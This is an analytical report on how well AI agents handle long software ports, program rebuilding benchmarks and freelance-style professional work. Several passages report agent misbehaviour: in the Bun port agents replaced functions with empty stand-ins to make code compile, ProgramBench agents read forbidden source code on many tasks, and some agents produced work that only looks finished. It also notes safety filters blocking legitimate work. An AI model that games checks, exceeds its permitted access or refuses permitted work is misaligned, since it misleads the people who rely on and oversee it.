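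Sumner's main job was to watch the agents and change their instructions when they went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, they were undoing each other's work with commands that affected shared files. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

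### Defects after the port

About two months after the merge, the port was known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. All have since been fixed, but there could be others not yet found. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, the code that updated a list of files was inside a debugging check. Zig runs code inside these checks in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so the feature worked for developers and broke for some users. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

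Even 1.39 million checks missed some errors. Bun's developers had written the tests to catch mistakes in the old program and had little reason to look for faults that only a translation could introduce.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs. When it builds the same project 2,000 times in a row, it uses 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. Some of this improvement comes from the Bun team's later cleanup, and the old code had room to improve. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley recalls that Sumner worked fast early on, often with mediocre engineering results. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't neutral either, but Sumner doesn't blame Zig for Bun's bugs.

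Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the port since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in an installed copy of Claude Code, which had a Bun version number newer than any public release.

Sumner says the switch made Claude Code start 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The software company Prisma had run into memory leaks and connections that didn't recover after a virtual machine paused and resumed. Its engineer Alexey Orlenko says the Rust version handled the same situations perfectly. Both reports come from Sumner's own article, so they are weak evidence of how often other users run into new defects.

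### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

Recreating a program is harder for an agent that can run the original but can't read its code. The agent has to work out what the program does and design the structure of a new one that does the same.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether an agent can recreate existing programs. It uses 25 programs, including file utilities, encryption tools and biology software. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run without limit, but has no internet access. It solves a task only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test.

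On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. Without hidden tests, it could store the expected answers in a table instead of writing a program that works them out. The grader also runs the agent's code on a separate system without the original program, so the agent can't pass by calling the original. Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat its current setup, and none succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a person would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Few users would notice the error, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes the task as solved, but it counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule.

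When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed the most complex tasks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, completing only simpler programs such as a calendar. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and sets different limits, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

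The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so memorization probably isn't the main reason agents succeeded, but it could still have helped.

### The same model at 56% and at zero

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is built on almost the same idea, but its results look very different. It gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. In the May 2026 results, no model fully rebuilt any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

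| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Standard for success | Every test | Every test |
| Claude Opus 4.7's score | 56% | 0% |

The programs differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but part of the gap seems to come from how agents decide they have finished. ProgramBench allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls, costing $3.81, and GPT-5.4 averaged only 16, so most of their runs evidently ended well short of the step limit. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the visible tests at any time and get a list of what is still wrong.

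ProgramBench agents could check their work by running the original program and comparing its output with their own. But they had to think of the comparisons themselves, and a program with dozens of options has far more combinations than anyone would try by chance. Persistence alone wasn't enough, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls per program and spent $27.09 but reached the 95% mark on only 1.6% of programs.

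The standard is also strict, since a program must pass every test and the typical program has 770. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 770 only about 46% of the time, and at 99% it would almost never pass them all. An agent can therefore score zero even if its rebuilt programs are useful, although Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can reveal a basic flaw.

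Some hidden tests may also unfairly use commands that are missing from the documentation, so an agent would have to guess that they exist. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no such tests, but critics have since pointed to two such commands in the tests for seqtk, a program that processes biological sequences.

Yang and colleagues also gave agents internet access but forbade them to look up the original code. According to the majority vote of nine AI judges, the three stronger models in that trial cheated on 20% to 36% of the tasks. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. Most of the cheating consisted of finding and reading the source code, which meant the agents were porting existing code instead of rebuilding the program.

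The study included no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, and current agents would probably do better.

### Building to a published standard

A standard describes what a program has to do but doesn't include a program to copy. The standard for the programming language C is an example, and anyone who writes a C compiler can test it on decades of existing C programs.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in about two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux, the core of many operating systems, and passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

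The tests worked well while they were many small programs, because each agent could work on a different failure. But Linux was one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and left the rest to the agents' compiler. This let the agents work in parallel again, each looking for faults in different files.

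The compiler could not fully replace GCC. It relied on GCC for a small part of the Linux startup process, and the programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC compiled with all optimization switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. One early user reported that it couldn't compile "hello world", a minimal test program, because it didn't find the system's standard files. Carlini called the work a clean-room build because the agents had no internet access, but the model had almost certainly been trained on the code of existing compilers.

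In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), the coding company Cursor described agents that worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Outside developers soon found that the published code didn't compile. They also objected to the description "from scratch", because the browser used existing libraries for some of its basic work. After repairs, the browser could display real pages, with visible errors.

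The browser worked less well than the compiler, possibly because it had ten times as much code. But the two projects also differed in how strictly they checked the agents' work. A compiler either produces a program that runs correctly or doesn't, whereas a browser can draw a page slightly wrong in many ways. And if nobody requires the code to compile, agents can keep adding to a program that doesn't run at all.

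### Building from a loose idea

Agents have improved fastest at building small web applications. On Vibe Code Bench, where agents build a working application from a written description, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.35% in June. Six months earlier, no model had reached 20%. The best model from any company other than Anthropic scored more than 20 points lower.

These descriptions are less exact than an existing program to copy, but they are specific enough to test against. Web applications also resemble each other. Most need accounts, forms and a database, and models have been trained on many examples, so an agent can often fill in missing details correctly by making the usual choice.

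Individual users start from much vaguer requests. The writers at Latent Space used GPT-6 Astra to build about a dozen tools for themselves, four of which replaced software they had paid for. They also made an "incomplete but functional" substitute for GitHub and Vercel, services for storing code and publishing websites, and trained a program to play a complicated board game.

The people who wanted these tools also judged them, and they could change their minds about a feature that turned out badly. That standard is much easier to meet than a stranger's specification. A tool for one small team can also leave out most of what a public service needs. The examples show that loose ideas can lead to useful software, but not how often, because the writers chose which projects to describe.

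The *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in Factorio, a video game about building factories. The agent writes code to place machines and conveyor belts, and in the open mode its only goal is to build the largest factory it can. In the original tests, models from early 2025 discovered improvements such as electric drills but couldn't set up production of complex goods such as electronic circuits. They had trouble with spatial layout and with tracing the causes of errors. These results are now out of date, but the design is still useful because a factory can always grow, so no agent can reach a perfect score.

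### Adding features to an existing program

Many loose requests concern a program that already exists. Snorkel AI, a data company, tests such requests in Senior SWE-bench, where agents add features to open-source projects or investigate difficult bugs. It reports a basic rate for solutions that work and a "tasteful" rate for those that also meet standards of design. The leading scores from Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* are:

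| Model | Works | Works and is well designed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% |

More than a third of the working solutions fail on design. Maintainers found something similar when they reviewed bug fixes that had passed the tests.

In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that all four models in its comparison did better on "design-and-build" tasks, which ask for open-ended features and leave more of the design to the agent, than on tasks overall. Claude Fable 5 produced good solutions to 45.0% of design-and-build tasks, compared with 29.1% of all tasks. Freedom can help because an agent may choose an approach it handles well, whereas fixing a bug requires finding its particular cause. These agents could also imitate the style of an existing project.

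### Extending code that an agent wrote

New programs usually need changes after they first work, and the next agent or person has to build on the existing code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests this with 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. In each problem, the agent writes a first version, then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. For example, a backup program first runs on a schedule, and later has to skip files that haven't changed.

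The agent sees a description and a few examples, but not the tests. It also chooses the structure, so a poor early choice can make later stages harder. The results include three ways of counting success:

| Model and effort setting | Main features work | Passes all tests for the stage | Also passed every earlier stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
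| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% |

With the newer models, the main features work about 70% of the time, but the agents miss many of the less obvious cases in the description. The last column is low partly because one missed case at the first stage makes every later stage count as a failure, even if the agent does the later work well.

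The benchmark also measures the code itself. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job):

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10} \text{CC}(f)\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}}{\sum_{f} \text{CC}(f)\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}}$$

Here CC is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop, and SLOC is its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each. The large function contributes 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones together contribute 10 × 5 × √16 = 200, so the erosion is 200/400 = 0.5.

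GPT-6 Astra has an erosion score of 0.56 at its extra-high setting, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 0.47, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.50 at extra high and 0.70 at medium. These scores are not clearly better than those of older models. GPT-5.4 appears three times with the same harness version and effort setting, and its erosion scores range from 0.28 to 0.51, so modest gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. However, GPT-6 Astra has the lowest share of repetitive or wasteful code on the leaderboard, at 16% of lines, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5.

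These figures are only weak evidence that messy code caused the failed stages. Claude Fable 5.1 has much lower erosion than GPT-5.6 Sol but passes slightly fewer stages. The leaderboard also includes no human programmers, so it can't show whether people's code would hold up better under the same changes.

Yang and colleagues compared agents' code with human code and found that the ProgramBench agents tended to put a whole program in a single file with long functions, whereas the original developers had divided it into many smaller parts. A large file isn't a problem for someone who only runs the program, but it makes it harder for a person to find the right place to make a change and for several agents to work on different parts at once.

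Bun's port avoided this by keeping the old structure. Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust version. It still isn't typical Rust. About 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's usual memory checks don't fully apply. The team expects to reduce that share.

In LibraryDesignBench, agents design libraries (collections of reusable code) for other agents to use. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score listed by Snorkel AI, at 48.9%.

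### Whether size or the lack of a check is the problem

A program's size does not seem to be the main difficulty. Bun had more than 30 times as much code as gotree, but took less time than the longest MirrorCode run, which lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The programs in SlopCode Bench are small tools, and the best agents still fail most of the stages.

But for the same kind of task, agents do worse on larger programs. On MirrorCode, failures are concentrated in the most complex programs. On ProgramBench, all the models do better on simple tools than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter. A bigger program has more behavior for the agent to discover and more parts that have to fit together. Both problems were smaller for Bun's agents, because the old code already defined the program's behavior and split neatly into 1,448 files.

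Whether agents could check their work explains more of the results. The Bun port and the C compiler both had large test suites that agents could run repeatedly, and both projects produced working programs of 100,000 lines or more. Agents on SlopCode Bench have to imagine the tests, and they miss the less obvious cases. The different results for Claude Opus 4.7 on MirrorCode and ProgramBench also fit this explanation, provided that a check must show the agent what is still wrong. Agents on ProgramBench could have used the original program as a check, but they didn't test it thoroughly enough.

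This explanation fits Vibe Code Bench less well, because agents do very well there from a description alone. A more likely reason is that they are familiar with the kinds of programs they have to build. An agent that has seen thousands of booking sites needs less feedback to build another one.

Tests also don't give agents a design for the program. The C compiler passed nearly all its tests, yet by the end of the project, adding a feature was likely to break an existing one. Bun's tests could not have prevented this either if the agents had designed the structure themselves. The Bun port had good tests and a human design, so we can't tell from it how far agents would have got with the tests alone.

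In the two large projects that worked, people wrote very little of the code and put their effort into making the task checkable. Carlini rebuilt the tests when the agents got stuck on Linux, and Sumner spent the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process that produced it.

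## Open-ended professional work

Programmers can often make a task checkable by writing more tests. That is much harder for a logo, an animated advertisement or a floor plan, which can meet every written requirement and still look too amateurish for any client to pay for. Researchers test agents on this kind of work by giving them real assignments and comparing the results with professionals' work.

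### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, computer-aided design (CAD), game development, video, audio and data analysis. Together they took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

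Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver work the client could use. The researchers, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, left out projects that involve physical work, teamwork or conversations with the client.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether it satisfies the brief as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

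The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could recognize successful work, because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked all the work that the graders had accepted. This makes false successes unlikely, though it wouldn't reveal good work that the graders had wrongly rejected.

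### What went wrong in 2025

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, so they were cheaper than average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 scored 2.1%, GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' comments from about 400 evaluations into four groups:

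| Problem | Share of the agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some work had several problems. Many of these failures had little to do with taste, since anyone who plays an 8-second video can tell it is too short. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that many failures happened because agents couldn't check and fix their own work, particularly in architecture and games, where checking means looking around a 3D model or playing the game.

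### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best automation rate has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1% in early July, so the researchers seem to have revised it slightly. These are some of the scores on the leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the number of projects that each percentage represents:

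| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |

The leaderboard has no margins of error, but standard statistics give a range of about 12% to 21% for Claude Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for the original Manus. Chance can't explain that improvement, but it could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

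The rise reflects both better models and the stronger harnesses used in the July tests. Agents worked in Claude Code or Codex, with a full desktop and more than 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and 3D work. They had up to 24 hours per project. The budget rose from $30 per project at launch to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

The new setup also had a second agent act as a critic. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

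The published results don't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The comparison between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is fairer because both used Claude Code with the same additions. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high, but it also had three times the budget, at $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that the professionals charged on average. The actual cost was probably lower, since the researchers set the budget so that few projects would reach it.

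The July results are the latest available for this benchmark. They predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best rate in December is probably higher than 15.8%.

### Work that only looks finished

The Center for AI Safety shows three of Claude Fable 5's July projects in detail, and none of them would be good enough for a client. One was to redesign an engagement ring, replacing its rectangular stone with a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded.

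Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture might approve the job and discover the problem only when a builder needed the model.

An automated judge can miss this too. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to grade the projects and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then greatly overestimated the newer models:

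| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. But a judge that can't operate 3D software well won't notice that the 3D model behind a picture is broken, so the overestimate could grow as agents get better at making work that looks finished. The critic agent in the harness probably has the same weakness.

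### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Freelance briefs are fairly self-contained, but an employee also has to know how an organization likes things done. Epoch AI tested six models on this kind of work, using 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list five areas in *The Epoch Brief*: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

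Epoch AI graded the models' work against rubrics based on what it expects from employees. In October 2026, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model, and no model reliably reached that standard in any of the five areas. According to Hong and colleagues, if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes on every task.

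In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style. It included so much information that the chart no longer communicated its point, while Epoch AI's designer produced a clean, simple chart. The agent had to work out for itself what made the examples good, including how much they left out.

Agents can already do simpler chart work. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task made the remaining set harder, so the 65% figure slightly understates how much of Epoch AI's routine work agents can do.

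Six models fell short in Hong's November follow-up, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capability index.

### Why 65% isn't two thirds of the way to automation

A rubric score adds up the criteria that a piece of work meets, but a client or manager has to decide whether to use the work as a whole. A research report with the right format, clear writing and a wrong conclusion may meet most of its criteria and still be worthless.

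The criteria that agents miss may also be the hardest to meet. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Getting from 65% to 100% may therefore take much more improvement than reaching 65% did.

Even if all criteria were equally hard, the share of finished tasks would lag far behind the average score. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

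| Average rubric score | Tasks that meet all 20 criteria |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

In practice, failures cluster, so agents will complete some tasks perfectly sooner than this example suggests. But it shows how the share of tasks an agent finishes can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. When its average score rises from 65% to 90%, the agent still fails most tasks, but with another 7 points it finishes more than half. Agents already finish Epoch AI's basic chart task more than half the time, and Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow.

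Work that scores 65% can be useful as a first draft. How much time it saves depends on how quickly the user can find and fix its problems.

### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets readers compare partial credit with finished work on the same runs. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 professional fields, ranging from finance and law to manufacturing. In a project led by the University of California, Berkeley, researchers asked more than 250 experts for work they had already completed, which had often taken days or weeks. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them.

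Agents work on a computer with the professional software they need already installed. Programs do most of the grading, for example by measuring the distance between the surface of the agent's 3D object and that of the correct one. When a language model judges a video or picture, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall opinion.

Many tasks have a requirement that the agent must meet before it can earn any points. Instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurately it would cut the rest of the part. If the work meets that requirement, it can earn partial credit for quality. The results of two leading agents show how much this matters:

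| Difficulty level | GPT-5.5 in Codex: average score | Full marks | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code: average score | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 64.7% | 38.1% | 63.4% | 34.3% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 36.0% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 20.9% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 got full marks on 24.0% of the tasks, the best result in the study. With partial credit, its average score on the same tasks was about 42%. Full marks may be a stricter standard than a client would use, since a slightly imperfect part can still be usable.

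These results are from June 2026 and don't include the GPT-6 models. The closest recent evidence for those comes from GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some failures happened because safety filters blocked work in cybersecurity, biology or AI alignment, so the scores reflect these restrictions as well as the models' abilities.

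### Why GDPval looks so different

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are much more favorable. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes it as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. A public set has 220 of these tasks, and expert graders considered 89% of them well specified. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval as evidence that models were already close to matching humans in 2025 on work such as writing, web research and administration. However, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its projects that year.

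That is an old result by now, and current models would probably do better on GDPval. But the contrast raises the question of why tests of professional work disagree so much. The main differences are:

| Benchmark | Length of the work for people | What the agent gets | Grader | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Median of 11.5 hours | Brief and files | Three people, who compare it with a professional's work | 15.8% accepted |
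| Epoch AI's tasks | Varies | About what a new employee gets | Epoch AI, with a rubric | 65% of criteria met |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | Description, files and professional software | Mostly programs | 24.0% with full marks, about 42% with partial credit |
| GDPval | Hours to days | A mostly well-specified task | Industry experts | Near human parity on some kinds of work in 2025 |

Partial credit explains much of the gap between Epoch AI's 65% and the lower scores. On the easiest level of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 also averaged about 65%, and it got full marks on 38.1% of the tasks. The average was the same on Epoch AI's tasks, but Epoch AI would not have accepted any of the work. An average rubric score is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks are finished.

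The choice of grader can change a result by almost as much. An automated judge would have given GPT-5.5 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index instead of 6.25% for the same work.

Project length is a less convincing explanation for these failures. METR calculates time horizons on the assumption that agents do worse on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain, but a steep decline like the one METR found should still have been visible.

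Epoch AI gave agents roughly the background a new employee would have, but an employee also learns from colleagues' comments. Missing information is probably a less common problem on the Remote Labor Index, because the freelancers who had done the work also supplied the briefs.

Agents most likely score higher on GDPval because of the type of work it covers. Writing, research and administration mostly produce text, which language models handle well. Mazeika and colleagues included far more design, audio and video in the Remote Labor Index because those are common in real freelance work. The Remote Labor Index is therefore a better guide for someone who hires illustrators, and GDPval is a better guide for someone who hires report writers.

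### Clear criteria and good taste

In Epoch AI's tests, the leading models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up a style from examples, designing a useful experiment or deciding what a result meant. GPT-6 Astra, for example, mistook its own setup error for a finding. Because the same models did all the tasks under the same conditions, this is better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

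GPT-5.5 got full marks slightly more often than Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, where programs check most of the work. But Claude Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work as a client would. This suggests that good results on measurable criteria don't guarantee work that people will accept, although the two benchmarks also cover different fields and Claude Fable 5 had a larger budget on the Remote Labor Index.

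But the divide between measurable work and taste doesn't fully explain which projects agents can complete. Even in 2025, agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index included logos and advertisements, which depend heavily on taste, as well as sound effects, reports and interactive charts. Agents can produce most of these as text or code, or as a single image or sound. An architecture project is harder because the plan, the 3D model and the pictures all have to show the same building.

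Tasks can be hard for agents even when the criteria are clear. Sun and colleagues included only work that could be checked objectively. They would reject "design an RPG game with monsters", for instance, but accept a request to recreate a particular game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with those in the original. Agents still failed to get full marks on more than three quarters of the tasks.

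Sun and colleagues examined failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and found that roughly three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote a quick script instead of using the software professionals use. Precise grading criteria don't help much with these failures, because the agent never sees the correct answer and may not know what an expert would check.

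Agents' scores also varied widely by field. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environmental work, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. All of these tasks have checkable results, so differences in checkability can't explain the gaps. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get much more practice during training on work that resembles coding.

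### Small samples and house standards

Epoch AI's evaluation has only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once. Scoring 85% instead of 30% on a single task would have raised an agent's average by 5 percentage points. The tie between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't show that they are equally good, and a slightly higher score in a later test could be luck.

The standard is also Epoch AI's own, and another organization might have published the cluttered chart. A score of 100% describes the work Epoch AI wants from its employees, who may not meet that standard on their first attempt either. When open-source maintainers reviewed code without knowing who wrote it, they rejected about a third of the human work that their own projects had already accepted. Adding employees' first drafts to Epoch AI's evaluation, without telling graders who wrote them, would show how far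 agents are from real colleagues rather than ideal ones.

The Remote Labor Index also doesn't show how often a second freelancer would match the first, because it has only one professional's version of each project. The freelancers also chose which past work to sell to the researchers, and they probably chose work they were proud of. Both factors could raise the standard above that of an average freelance job.

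The choice of projects may also raise or lower the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming (work on the parts of a website that users don't see) because graders couldn't easily assess it on the index's web platform. Agents might have done well at it. But they also excluded tutoring, project management and other work with people, which could be harder for agents. Outsiders can't examine 230 of the 240 projects because they are private. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* gives the verdict "Not enough info".

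These are good reasons not to treat 15.8% or 65% as a precise measure of what agents can do, but weaker reasons to doubt that the best agents still fail at most of these tasks. Epoch AI's house style can't have affected Agents' Last Exam, where programs do most of the grading, or the Remote Labor Index, where graders judge the work from a client's point of view. Sample size also matters little for the Remote Labor Index, because even the top of Claude Fable 5's likely range is only 21%.

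A more serious limitation is that benchmark designers often look for tasks that agents can't yet do. Sun and colleagues put the hardest tasks in a separate level, SemiAnalysis advertises the difficulty of GDPx, and Epoch AI dropped the chart task once agents had mastered it. Readers therefore can't use these scores to estimate the share of all professional work that agents could take over. The Remote Labor Index comes closer, because the time people took to complete its projects matches that for a random sample of Upwork jobs, but only for the kinds of freelance work it includes.

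For an individual employer, a small test judged by the employer's own standard may be the most useful kind. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho recommends choosing tasks people regularly do at work, having agents try them, and repeating the test as models improve. Agents failed all the tasks from Ho's own job in that first trial. The result is weak evidence about other jobs, but it answered Ho's question about his own, and Epoch AI learned from the later evaluation which chart work it could start to automate.

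## Why people still correct agents, and what it costs

An agent that fails most open-ended jobs can still be useful if the person who assigned the work helps correct or finish it. A manager can ask for a simpler version of a cluttered chart, and a bookkeeper can type in the receipts that an agent couldn't read. Whether this saves time depends on how often the agent needs help and how long the help takes.

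### Four kinds of correction

People correct agents in four main ways, and each deals with a different kind of failure:

| Correction | Failure it addresses | Example from the receipts job |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying missing context | The agent guesses something that only the user knows | The bookkeeper explains which of two cards belongs to the company |
| Steering midway | The agent builds on an early mistake or gets stuck in a loop | The bookkeeper sees the agent reading dollars as euros and stops it |
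| Checking the result | The agent doesn't notice or report a failure | The bookkeeper compares the list of unmatched charges with the statement |
| Repairing or redoing the work | The result is wrong, incomplete or not ready to use | The bookkeeper adds three charges that the agent left out |

Context is usually easiest to supply at the start, but it prevents only some failures. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 agents on extending published AI research by changing its code. The best agent succeeded about 33% of the time. With hints written by people, the best success rate was still below 44%. Current agents would probably do much better.

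Steering an agent early can save a lot of work. During the port of Bun, Sumner noticed within two minutes that the agents were undoing each other's changes. But someone has to watch the agents to catch problems that early, and the time spent watching reduces the time the agents save.

Checking agents' work can take up much of the time they save on writing code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on old scientific programs. Agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results.

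People often have to fix an agent's work even when the main part is right. METR (2025) estimated that fixing agents' code that had passed the tests would take about a third of the time a developer had needed for the whole task.

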